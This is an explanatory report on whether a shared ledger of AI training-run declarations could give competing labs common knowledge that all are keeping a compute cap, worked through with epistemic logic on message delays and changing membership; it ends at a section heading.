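# Can a shared ledger of AI training-run declarations give labs common knowledge that all parties are following the agreed protocol?

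## The question and the terms it needs

A registry of AI training runs is a shared record in which competing developers would declare the large computations that produce new AI models. It would support an agreement among them, such as one requiring each developer to declare every training run above a certain size and start none above a cap. *Common knowledge* is a term from epistemic logic, the study of what people and machines know, including what they know about one another. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Whether a registry could give developers common knowledge that all of them are keeping the agreement depends partly on how computer networks work and partly on what a written record can establish.

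Some people inside the AI companies now want such an agreement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and their number had reached 1,324 by the start of August, according to Willison (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not promise to slow down. They said the means were missing because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

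Anthropic had already acted on that reasoning. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its main justification was a collective action problem, since the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the frontier developers do. The Trump administration has made the same argument about countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the argument as "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

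Labs sometimes slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause model training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a training delay that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral. But these are steps that a company believes it can take whatever its rivals are doing, unlike a lasting cap.

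If the companies mean what they say, their situation is a poor fit for the prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for it and the one used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so proof that a rival had stopped would change nothing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes different preferences. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". According to the passage, which Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes at length, developers would have to be able to check that the others have really slowed and that no bad actor is using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. A company with those preferences lacks assurance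 about its rivals, and a shared record might provide some. It is harder to tell whether the preferences are real, since a company commits itself to little by making a conditional promise while nobody can meet the condition.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, explained his signature in July by writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He hoped that labs would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. The term "common knowledge" fits because, although many of the signatories presumably held the opinion already, a public list lets each of them see that the others hold it and that the others can see this too. But this is common knowledge of an opinion about what may be needed. A working mechanism would require common knowledge about conduct, for example that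 no developer is training a larger model than it agreed to. A signature is good evidence of an opinion, because signing is a way of stating one, but it is only a claim about conduct.

### Training runs, declarations and the registry

A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model performs well on a large body of data. People measure its size by its *compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a training run large when its compute exceeds an agreed threshold. They acknowledge that compute, which can be counted, is a stand-in for dangerous development, which an ideal agreement would restrict. They think the field understands AI safety too poorly for anyone to say precisely which development is dangerous.

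A *declaration* is a developer's own statement that it is doing, or plans, a training run of a given size. The *registry* is the shared record of these declarations, to which members can add entries and from which they can remove none. ("Ledger" is the general word for a record of that kind.) Declarations would come on top of whatever disclosures the law already requires. An invented entry might look like this:

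| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Lab A |
| Start date | 1 March 2027 |
| Planned compute | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Hash of sealed file | 7c1e…b40a |

This training run would take 100,000 chips about 116 days (10⁷ seconds) if each chip completed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

The last field is a hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file. Anyone who has the file can recompute the string, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Lab A can record its data sources, model design and chip locations in a file, keep the file private, and publish only the hash. An auditor who opens the file a year later can use the hash to check whether Lab A has altered it since, but not whether its contents were true in the first place.

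Scher and Thiergart describe a different kind of registry, in which a data center logs what its chips have been doing so that it can later argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Those entries describe machines that an inspector can go and count, whereas a declaration describes what a company says it is doing.

### Two things that "the agreed protocol" can mean

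In computer science, a protocol is a rule for behavior. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) defines it as a function that takes all the information an agent has at a given moment and returns the agent's next action. In the paper, an agent is *honest* if it has followed the protocol since it joined. In ordinary speech, "the agreed protocol" among AI developers would more likely mean the promises they had made about building AI.

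The *ledger protocol* and the *development agreement* are separate sets of rules. The ledger protocol governs how members post entries to the record, copy them and extend the shared sequence. The development agreement governs what members do outside the record, such as declaring every training run above one size and starting none above another. An honest member, in Halpern and Pass's sense, has kept to the ledger protocol, while a *compliant* member has kept to both sets of rules.

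Suppose Lab C posts its entries in the right format, relays other labs' entries and never tries to rewrite an old one. It is also training a model at four times the cap in a rented data center, and it has not declared the run. Lab C is honest in the sense that it follows the rules for posting and relaying entries, but it is not compliant, even though every copy of the registry is in order.

Writing the duty to declare into the ledger protocol would not close the gap. Lab C would no longer count as honest, but the other labs could not tell from the record which members were honest. Halpern and Pass face a milder version of this problem with contracts. In their first model, two players decide whether to sign a contract, and signing is an action outside the ledger. In a later version, signing means adding a digitally signed copy to the ledger, so the ledger's contents determine whether the contract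 has been signed. This works because a signature is data. The ledger can hold only a statement about a training run, not the run itself, and the answer to this report's question depends on that difference.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

In this field, a party is usually said to know a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the party cannot tell apart from the actual one. This is stricter than the everyday definition. Halpern and Moses (1990) worked it out for networks of computers in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, and Halpern and Pass use it for blockchains. The notation $K_A\varphi$ means that party A knows the fact $\varphi$.

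Under the definition Halpern and Moses adopt, a party can know only what is true, so a well-founded belief that turns out to be false was never knowledge. A party also counts as knowing everything that follows from its evidence, even if nobody there has done the reasoning. Halpern and Moses mention an alternative in which a computer knows only what is in its database. A lab would then know only what its copy of the registry contained, which makes this alternative useless for asking about things that nobody entered. The definition they adopt allows such questions. Let $\varphi$ be "Lab C has started no training run above the cap". Lab A knows $\varphi$ only if $\varphi$ is true in every possible situation in which Lab A has seen exactly what it has in fact seen.

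For a group G, $E_G\varphi$ means that everyone in G knows $\varphi$. Putting one E in front of another gives the higher levels: $E_G^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$, and $E_G^{k+1}\varphi$ is $E_G E_G^k\varphi$. Common knowledge, $C_G\varphi$, is all the levels together:

$$C_G\varphi = E_G\varphi \wedge E_G^2\varphi \wedge E_G^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Halpern and Moses put *distributed knowledge* at the other end of the scale. It is what someone would know if they knew everything that each member of the group knows. The labs have this from the start, because if every lab keeps track of its own training runs, then between them they already know whether anyone has broken the agreement. They lack a way to get that knowledge from the lab that has it to the labs that want it, and a lab that has broken the agreement has good reason to withhold it.

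The gap between E and C shows up with only three labs. Let $\varphi$ now be "Lab A has cancelled its big training run". Lab A tells the truth, but it may tell either of the others or neither. It phones Lab B with the news, then phones Lab C, and mentions neither call to the other lab. Five situations are possible:

| Situation | A has cancelled | A has told B | A has told C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
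| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |

The actual situation is 1. Lab B has had its call and cannot tell 1 from 2. A has cancelled in both, so B knows $\varphi$. Lab C cannot tell 1 from 3, and A has cancelled in both of those too, so C also knows $\varphi$. Lab A knows that it has cancelled. All three labs therefore know $\varphi$, so $E\varphi$ holds.

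B cannot rule out situation 2, in which C has heard nothing. In situation 2, C could not rule out situation 5, in which A has not cancelled at all, so C would not know $\varphi$. B therefore does not know that C knows $\varphi$. This means $E^2\varphi$ is false, so $\varphi$ is not common knowledge.

Suppose B would cancel its own training run if it could count on C to cancel as well, and C will cancel only if it knows that A has. C does know, but B cannot be sure of that, so B keeps training. A second round of separate calls, in which A tells B that C knows and tells C that B knows, would bring the group to $E^2\varphi$ but no further, because B would not know whether C had received a second call. More rounds would add more levels, but never all of them. A single conference call would establish every level at once, because everyone would hear the news and know that everyone else was hearing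 it too.

Halpern and Moses make the point with an old puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that she is. If there are two muddy children, Alice and Bob, both say no the first time. If Alice were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so Alice now knows that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way about himself, and both say yes to the second question. With $k$ muddy children, it takes $k$ questions. When $k$ is two or more, every child can already see that someone is muddy before the father says so. But the children have only $E^{k-1}$ of "someone is muddy" at that point, and the muddy children need $E^k$ for their proof. Telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped them.

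Halpern and Moses describe a case in which all the levels of knowledge are equivalent. Several processors share a single memory, and what they know depends only on its contents, so anything one of them knows is immediately common knowledge. A registry that worked this way would act as a permanent conference call. In practice, each lab would hold its own copy, and new entries would reach the copies by message at slightly different times. When processors have separate memories connected by a network, the levels are no longer equivalent, and the processors can reach one level without reaching the next.

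### Runs, points and local states

So far, this report has used "situation" in place of some more exact terms. A *run* is one complete history of a system, including who was in it, what they sent, and when each message arrived. A *point* is a run together with a time. An agent's *local state* at a point is all the information it has there. For Halpern and Pass, that means what it started with, the messages it has sent and received, and the outcomes of any coin tosses it has made, so their agents never forget anything. Anything else relevant belongs to the state of the "environment", where Halpern and Pass would put, for instance, the list of which agents are honest. Lab A cannot tell two points apart when its local state is the same at both. It knows a fact at a point when the fact is true at every point it cannot tell apart from that one.

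AI developers call a training job a "run", but in the logic, "run" on its own means a history. "Training run" always means the computation. An *undeclared run* is a training run that a developer did not declare even though the agreement required it.

Formally, a system is the set of all runs that could happen, and whoever builds the model has to decide which runs to include. That choice can create common knowledge by assumption. If we assume that Lab A always phones both of the other labs or neither, we remove situations 2, 3 and 4 from the table above, and A's two private calls are then enough for common knowledge. Similarly, a model that leaves out every run in which a lab trains in secret makes it common knowledge that no lab does so, even though nobody has learned anything. A fair test of the registry has to include those runs, because the possibility of secret training is the reason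 anyone would want a registry.

The first obstacle to such a test is delay, which rules out common knowledge in the strict sense even if nobody cheats. Weaker forms allow for late messages and changing membership. Halpern and Pass proved when a blockchain provides one of these forms, and their theorem can be applied to a registry kept by rival developers. The hard case is a training run that nobody posted, for which the developers would need something besides the registry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company and calls this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Even evaluators will leave some doubt, so it also matters how much shared doubt developers can tolerate and still hold back.

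## Why delayed messages rule out strict common knowledge

New entries would reach the labs' copies of the registry at different times, and occasionally not at all. The classic illustration of how such delays and losses affect common knowledge is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. On the night in this example, he happens to get through every time.

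Even so, the generals cannot attack. General A sends a message proposing dawn, and General B receives it. A will not attack until he knows it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgment. B does not know whether the acknowledgment arrived, so he cannot count on A to attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgment, but whoever sent the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

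Halpern and Moses turn this into a proof by counting deliveries. Suppose that a plan leads both generals to attack, that neither ever attacks alone under it, and that nobody attacks if no message gets through. Take the smallest number of deliveries after which they attack. The general who sent the last of those messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would have attacked even if it had been lost. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would have attacked too, without receiving it. One fewer delivery would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

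A safe attack requires common knowledge that both sides are attacking. A's decision depends only on what he has seen, so he attacks in every situation that looks the same to him as this one. Because nobody ever attacks alone, B attacks in all of those situations too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and B knows it for the same reason. Since this is true whenever they attack, each also knows that the other knows, and so on through every level. But as with Lab A's rounds of phone calls, each delivered message adds at most one level, and no finite number of levels is enough.

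Halpern and Moses extend the result to any system in which messages can always fail. In such a system, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge without any messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, whether or not anyone sends a message.

The generals require certainty that if one attacks, the other will too. Halpern and Moses point out that it is easy to design a plan that makes this very probable, given suitable assumptions about how often messengers get through. Labs can also resend an entry until every copy of the registry has it. Uncertain arrival times are a harder problem for a registry, because they rule out common knowledge even if every message arrives.

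### Everyone has to learn at the same instant

Suppose a fact is not common knowledge between Lab A and Lab B at 1:59 pm but is at 2:00 pm. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is, because adding "everyone knows" to any level in the endless list gives another level already in the list. So at 2:00 Lab B knows that the fact is common knowledge.

What Lab B knows depends only on its local state. If that state had not changed since 1:59, Lab B would already have known at 1:59 that the fact was common knowledge. Only true things can be known, so the fact would have been common knowledge at 1:59, which contradicts our assumption that it was not. Lab B's state must therefore have changed in that minute, and Lab A's must have too, by the same argument. The argument holds for any interval, however short, so if a fact becomes common knowledge during an interval, the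 local state of every member of the group must change during it.

An ordinary message changes the sender's state when it leaves and the receiver's state only later, when it arrives. Waiting does not fix this if the message is undated, because the labs then have no moment at which both can be sure of everything.

### An undated declaration

Suppose Lab A posts an undated declaration at noon. Both labs know that an entry takes either one or two hours to reach Lab B's copy of the ledger, and they don't communicate in any other way. This entry takes one hour. Write $\varphi$ for "Lab A has posted the declaration".

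Lab B knows $\varphi$ at 1 pm. Lab A has to allow for slow delivery, so it does not know that B knows $\varphi$ until 2 pm. At 2 pm, A still thinks the entry might have only just arrived. In that case, B would think A might have posted it at 1 pm and so might be waiting until 3 pm to be sure of delivery. A therefore has to wait until 3 pm before it knows that B knows that A knows that B knows $\varphi$. The same reasoning then starts again from 3 pm.

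| Times "A knows that B knows" is repeated before $\varphi$ | When it first holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pm |
| 2 | 3 pm |
| 3 | 4 pm |
| 10 | 11 pm |
| 100 | 5 pm, four days later |

Each repetition takes an hour, which is the difference between the fastest delivery and the slowest. Common knowledge requires infinitely many repetitions, so the labs never reach it. If better equipment cut the difference to one second, the labs would gain 86,400 repetitions a day and still have infinitely many to go. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) makes the same point about a difference of a nanosecond.

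Even slight uncertainty about how long an entry takes to arrive rules out strict common knowledge. The length of the delay does not matter. If every entry took exactly two hours to arrive, and both labs knew this, an entry posted at noon would be common knowledge at 2 pm.

Replies do not help either if the labs' clocks may disagree. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) compares two histories of a long correspondence. In history 1, A's messages take one hour to arrive and B's take two. In history 2, A's take two hours and B's take one, and B's clock is an hour behind where it was in history 1. A cannot tell the histories apart because each reply arrives three hours after A wrote. B cannot tell them apart either, because its clock shows the same time for each message in both histories, even though B receives and sends every message an hour later in history 2.

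Suppose a fact first became common knowledge at 5 pm in history 1. Lab A would know at 5 pm that it was common knowledge. Since A cannot tell the two histories apart, the fact would also be common knowledge at 5 pm in history 2, and Lab B would know this. But B's state at 5 pm in history 2 is the same as its state at 4 pm in history 1, so the fact would already have been common knowledge at 4 pm in history 1, which contradicts the assumption. The argument still works if each lab dates its messages by its own clock, as long as neither can find out how far the clocks differ.

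### Dates on a shared clock

If both labs read the same clock, a timestamp makes common knowledge possible. Suppose Lab A's entry is stamped "posted at noon", and both labs know that no entry takes more than two hours to arrive. At 2 pm the posting becomes common knowledge. Lab B can rule out a 1 pm posting because of the timestamp, so the chain of doubts cannot continue. Lab A still does not know whether the entry arrived at 1 pm or 2 pm, but it knows the entry arrived by 2 pm.

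Halpern and Pass describe a contract that works this way. The contract comes into force at noon if the attorneys have the signatures by 11:30 am on a global clock. It is common knowledge that messages from the attorneys arrive within five minutes, so everyone has heard by 11:35 that the signatures are in. At noon everyone knows that the contract is in force, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on through every level. The parties can hear the news at different times because they all agree on a later time at which it takes effect.

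This depends on the parties having the noon rule, the clock and the five-minute limit in common before anyone signed. If one party thought messages might take an hour, it could not be sure at noon that the others had heard. The founders of a registry would have to settle the same things before the first declaration.

Real clocks never agree exactly. Halpern and Moses prove that if there is any uncertainty about both the clocks and the message delivery times, no new fact becomes common knowledge. Taken literally, this means that even a conference call can't make a new fact common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses observe that, because internet delays fluctuate, none of the new ideas people raise in a video meeting are common knowledge when it ends.

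Fagin and colleagues offer one way out of this. Whether simultaneity is possible depends on how finely we measure time, and a model that measures it in minutes may have no uncertainty about timing. They consider a coarse model good enough if the requirements it meets are also met in the finer model. In the muddy children puzzle, for example, each child might take between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says. The children still give the right answers, so we can treat them as hearing him simultaneously, unless the puzzle requires them to answer at exactly the same instant. By this test, labs that have to stop their training runs by the end of a given day can ignore differences of a few seconds between their clocks.

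### Three weaker forms

Another option is to keep measuring time finely but accept something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define three weaker forms, which differ in what they require of the network and in how closely they let a group coordinate.

| Form | What it means | What it needs | What a group can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict common knowledge | Everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, all at one instant | A moment that all members can recognize as the same | Act at exactly the same time |
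| Time-stamped common knowledge | When its own clock reads T, each member knows the fact, knows that the others know it when theirs read T, and so on | Dated messages, with known limits on delivery time and on the difference between clocks | Act when its own clock reads T |
| Δ-common knowledge | Within time Δ everyone knows that within time Δ everyone knows, and so on | Delivery within a known time | Act within Δ of one another |
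| Eventual common knowledge | Everyone will at some time know that everyone will at some time know, and so on | Certain delivery, with no time limit | Make sure that if one acts, all do at some time |

Lab A's undated entry provides Δ-common knowledge, with Δ equal to two hours, as soon as A posts it. Everyone will know about the posting within two hours, and everyone who knows about it knows that everyone will know within that time. Fagin and colleagues show how the generals could use this if their messenger were certain to arrive within a known time. General A sends the order and attacks at once, and General B attacks on receiving it. In the same way, Lab A could cancel a training run as it posts the news, and Lab B could cancel its own when the news arrives, at most two hours later.

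The labs must be able to tolerate those two hours. Halpern and Moses compare the interval to the "window of vulnerability" in a database with copies at several sites, when only some copies show a new transaction. If Lab A acted as though it had full common knowledge from the moment of posting, it would be wrong about what Lab B knew until the entry arrived. That error could be serious in a race to seize a market, but it hardly matters for a training run that lasts months.

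A date on the entry makes the window much smaller without speeding up delivery. Suppose again that entries take at most two hours to arrive, and that the labs' clocks differ by at most one minute. An entry that A posts at noon on its own clock reaches B by 2:01 pm on B's clock. The labs then have time-stamped common knowledge of the posting, with T equal to 2:01 pm. Their clocks reach 2:01 within a minute of each other, so this is also Δ-common knowledge with Δ equal to one minute, compared with two hours for an undated entry.

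Eventual common knowledge is much weaker. Halpern and Moses prove that if delivery has no time limit, messages cannot create Δ-common knowledge for any Δ. Lab B could promise to follow Lab A's cancellation eventually, but not by any particular date, and such a promise is of little use if the cap expires in a year. If messages can be lost, the generals cannot attain even eventual common knowledge. Under any plan that guarantees the second general will eventually follow the first, neither ever attacks.

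Formally, all these definitions refer to themselves. Halpern and Moses define Δ-common knowledge of $\varphi$ as the most inclusive state $X$ that satisfies

$$X = E^{\Delta}(\varphi \wedge X)$$

where $E^{\Delta}$ means that each member comes to know the statement in brackets at some time in an interval of length Δ that contains the present. In words, within Δ everyone knows both the fact and that the group is in this state. For eventual common knowledge, this is stronger than the list of levels. Imagine that the generals' messenger keeps getting through forever. They will reach every level at some time, but they never have eventual common knowledge, because at every stage the next message might have failed.

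Under the definition of $E^{\Delta}$, each member needs to know a fact only at some moment in the interval, so if the fact changes, the group can count as knowing both a statement and its opposite within one interval. For example, "Lab A's chips are idle" could be true at noon and false at 1 pm, with both times in the same interval. This problem does not arise for facts that stay true once they are true, provided that the members forget nothing. A registry should therefore record statements such as "Lab A declared a training run on March 1" and leave out statements about what a lab is doing "now".

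### Knowledge tied to events

Common knowledge is traditionally defined by what everyone knows at a given instant. Gonczarowski and Moses think this definition is wrong because they see no reason why common knowledge should depend on instants. They define it by what each party knows when a particular event happens to it, so the time at the other lab doesn't matter. For Lab A's declaration, the events would be A posting the entry and B receiving it. When A posts the entry, it knows that B, on receiving it, will know that A knew when posting that B would know, and so on without end.

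To define this exactly, they choose for each member $i$ an event $\psi_i$ that $i$ always notices when it happens. Member $i$ knows $\varphi$ at $\psi_i$ if the event happens at some time in the history and $i$ knows $\varphi$ whenever it does. If $E_{@\psi}\varphi$ means that this is true of every member, the new form of common knowledge is

$$C_{@\psi}\varphi = E_{@\psi}\varphi \wedge E_{@\psi}^2\varphi \wedge E_{@\psi}^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

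Where nobody's knowledge changes over time, this is the same as the old definition.

By this definition, Lab A's undated declaration is common knowledge between A when it posts and B when it receives the declaration, though under the old definition it never is. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that this works exactly when the chosen events *co-occur*, meaning that in every possible history either all of them happen or none does. Their example is a carrier pigeon that takes seven to eight hours to carry a note between two cities. If pigeons always arrive, the note is common knowledge between the sender when the bird leaves and the receiver when it lands.

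Co-occurrence is the same condition that Fagin and colleagues called eventual coordination. One thing the new definition adds is a way to handle deadlines, because the fact that the parties have in common can include "and each of us will hear in time". In one of Gonczarowski and Moses's games, General A has to launch his attack by period 49 and General B by period 99. A knows from the start whether conditions are good, but his message takes 50 or 51 periods to arrive, so he must commit before B has heard anything. He can do so safely because B is certain to hear before B's own deadline. The two attack successfully whenever conditions are good, although they never have common knowledge of the conditions in the old sense.

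They also prove a result about games of this kind that covers many ways the generals might learn about conditions and communicate. If a failed attack is infinitely bad, the best equilibrium is for each general to attack as soon as he takes part in common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both are in time. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot end up with different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. They show that this still holds under the new definition when messages arrive at uncertain times, as long as the event is not one like "it rains today", which may be true when a message leaves and false when it arrives.

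The definition still requires guaranteed delivery. If a message can be lost, then in some possible history Lab A posts and Lab B never receives the post, so the two events do not co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a defect, because the useful consequences of common knowledge are also lost in the electronic mail game, where any message may fail to arrive. They argue that nothing still achievable in that game should be called common knowledge.

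What the message proves also matters. In the generals example, General A sends word that conditions are good only when they are, so the good conditions become common knowledge along with the message. Lab A's entry likewise proves that Lab A has declared a training run of a certain size, but it would prove the run's actual size only if Lab A could not misstate it.

The designers of a registry can therefore solve the problem of delay if it is the only problem. They could require every entry to carry a date from a common time standard, allow a full day for delivery, and have each entry take effect at noon on the second day after posting. If the labs' clocks agree to within a second, the labs have Δ-common knowledge of the entry at that noon, with Δ equal to one second. A wait of a day or two is short compared with a training run that takes months. An outage that cut a lab off for more than the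 allowed day would break the guarantee, so the designers would have to decide how much longer a wait to accept for protection against longer outages. The guarantee also depends on a fixed list of labs that date their entries truthfully. Labs that join later would need a more lasting form of knowledge, which Halpern and Pass call Δ-□-common knowledge.

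## Common knowledge in a group whose members change

The forms of common knowledge described so far all apply to a fixed list of labs, G. But a registry that lasts for years will gain members as new companies reach the frontier and lose them as others close or withdraw, and some members may stop following the ledger protocol.

Suppose the founders set G = {A, B, C} and Lab D joins in March. Common knowledge in G implies nothing about what Lab D knows. The founders could instead include every lab that might ever join, but then "everyone in G knows" would be false from the start, because Lab D does not know about the entries until it joins. Dishonest members cause a similar problem. If Lab C stops updating its copy of the ledger, it will not know about new entries, so they cannot become common knowledge in any group that includes Lab C. The founders want a guarantee that applies to whichever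 labs are honest members at a given time.

Moses and Tuttle (1987), in *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, worked out how to state such guarantees. They studied networks in which some processors are faulty and lose messages, and the working processors must all act at the same moment. Which processors are working differs from one history to another, so they replaced the fixed list of agents with an *indexical set*, a rule S that picks out a set of agents S(r, m) at each point, where r is the history and m is the time. A fixed list is the special case in which the rule picks the same agents at every point. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning about Knowledge*, call these sets "nonrigid". One of their examples is the membership of a system that agents can join and leave.

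Halpern and Pass use two indexical sets. $\mathcal{A}$ contains the agents now in the system, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains those of them who are honest. (The script $\mathcal{A}$ is unrelated to Lab A.) "Honest" still means only that an agent has followed the ledger protocol since joining, so a lab that trains in secret can belong to $\mathcal{H}$.

### Members who do not know whether they belong

In this model a lab always knows whether it is in the system. It may not know whether it is honest, because a software fault can make it break the ledger protocol without anyone at the lab noticing.

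Suppose the protocol requires each lab to check the digital signature on every entry it receives. Lab C's copy contains an entry that appears to come from Lab A. Let $\varphi$ be "Lab A posted this entry". Lab C cannot tell two situations apart:

| Situation | Lab C's software | The entry | Is Lab C honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checked the signature | Lab A posted it | yes |
| 2 | skipped the check because of a fault | a forgery | no |

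In situation 1, which is the actual one, Lab C is honest and $\varphi$ is true, but Lab C does not know $\varphi$ because it cannot rule out situation 2. If "everyone in $\mathcal{H}$ knows $\varphi$" required plain knowledge, it would be false here, and the possibility of such a fault would by itself stop the entry from becoming common knowledge.

Lab C does know that *if* it is honest, Lab A posted the entry. Moses and Tuttle build their definition on this conditional knowledge. In the notation of Halpern and Pass, with ⇒ for "if … then",

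$$B_i^S\varphi = K_i(i \in S \Rightarrow \varphi)$$

$$E_S\varphi = \bigwedge_{i \in S} B_i^S\varphi \qquad\qquad C_S\varphi = E_S\varphi \wedge E_S^2\varphi \wedge E_S^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

The large ∧ means that the statement holds for every member of S. The bracket in the first line encloses the whole implication, as in Halpern and Pass's formal semantics. One line of their paper instead has $K_i(i \in S) \Rightarrow \varphi$, which would be true of any lab that did not know it was honest, whatever $\varphi$ was.

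Moses and Tuttle chose this definition to preserve the link between common knowledge and acting together. A processor that acts may be faulty, so it may not know that a working processor is acting, but it does know that if it is working, then a working processor is acting. With the conditional definition, they prove that whenever the working processors act together, it is common knowledge among them that the conditions for the action hold. With plain knowledge, this can fail. Fagin and colleagues mention a case in their textbook where processors must all choose 0 or all choose 1, and faulty ones may fail to send or receive messages. A working processor can choose 0 and still think it possible that the working processors are choosing 1, because it cannot tell whether it or the others are faulty.

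$B_i$ is closer to belief than to knowledge, because it can be wrong. In situation 2, $B_i\varphi$ still holds for Lab C, although the entry is a forgery. Only labs outside S can be wrong in this way. If a lab is in S, its conditional applies to the actual situation, so $\varphi$ must be true.

How much is lost by settling for this depends on how agents can fail. *Byzantine* agents can deviate from the protocol in any way, including by lying. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) proves that no agent can know that it is correct when such agents are possible, or know outright that even a simple event has occurred. The conditional form is then the natural fallback. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025) deals with milder failures, in which a processor only crashes. It uses plain knowledge because a processor's own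 state shows whether it has crashed. Labs likewise know whether they are members of $\mathcal{A}$, so $B_i$ and $K_i$ agree.

At the higher levels, the set of honest labs is determined separately in each situation that some lab considers possible, so no lab needs a list of the honest labs. $E_{\mathcal{H}}^2\varphi$ means that in every situation that an honest lab considers possible and in which it is honest, every lab $i$ that is honest *in that situation* has $B_i\varphi$.

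We can also test $C_S\varphi$ without counting levels. A step leads from one point to another that some lab cannot tell apart from it, provided that the lab is in S at both points. $C_S\varphi$ is true at the actual point if $\varphi$ holds at every point reachable from there in any number of steps. In the earlier example of Lab A's private phone calls, a path of such steps led through a situation in which Lab C had heard nothing to one in which Lab A had not cancelled. If Lab C were dishonest in the situation where it had heard nothing, that path would not be allowed, because the doubts of dishonest labs do not count.

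### Covering labs that join later

Δ-common knowledge, which allows each level a delay of Δ, does not fully protect newcomers. Halpern and Pass write $\bigcirc^{\Delta}\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ will be true when Δ has passed" and define Δ-common knowledge among the honest as

$$\bigcirc^{\Delta}E_{\mathcal{H}}\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \bigcirc^{\Delta}E_{\mathcal{H}}\bigcirc^{\Delta}E_{\mathcal{H}}\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \cdots$$

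Each level is about the labs that are honest members at one particular moment. Suppose Δ is one day and the labs share an accurate clock. The registry delivers new entries to existing members within a day and sends old entries to new members once a day, at noon. Lab A posts a declaration at noon on February 1. Every lab that is an honest member at noon on February 2 has the declaration by then, and the same is true at noon on each later day. The labs know all of this in advance, so every level holds and the honest labs have Δ-common knowledge of the posting.

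Lab D joins at 1 pm on March 10. Its copy of the registry stays empty until noon the next day, so for 23 hours it is an honest member that doesn't know about Lab A's declaration. Δ-common knowledge permits this because each of its levels concerns what members know at noon. If Lab D searches the registry on the afternoon of March 10 for large training runs by its rivals, it will find none.

Halpern and Pass close the gap with the operator □, which means "now and at every later time". *Δ-□-common knowledge* is

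$$C_{\mathcal{H}}^{\bigcirc^{\Delta}\square}\varphi = \bigcirc^{\Delta}\square E_{\mathcal{H}}\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \bigcirc^{\Delta}\square E_{\mathcal{H}}\bigcirc^{\Delta}\square E_{\mathcal{H}}\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \cdots$$

At every moment from noon on February 2, every lab that is then an honest member must know about the declaration. The registry fails this condition because Lab D was a member for 23 hours before it knew. It would meet the condition if it gave each new lab the whole record before counting it as a member. As long as there are honest members, $\varphi$ must also stay true, since they can't know something false, and dated statements about past postings do stay true.

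Some groups can manage with a weaker condition. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, give the example of firefighters who start clearing a burning building before anyone knows which colleagues will turn up. Each firefighter needs the right beliefs only while doing their own part, including beliefs about what the others will believe when they do theirs. Friedenberg and Halpern call this action-stamped common belief and define it for indexical sets so that it covers people who arrive late. It would suit a registry whose members only had to act occasionally, for instance to approve a new rule. A lab that stays under a cap is doing its part all the time, so it would need the beliefs all the time, which □ provides.

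### Four labs from February to June

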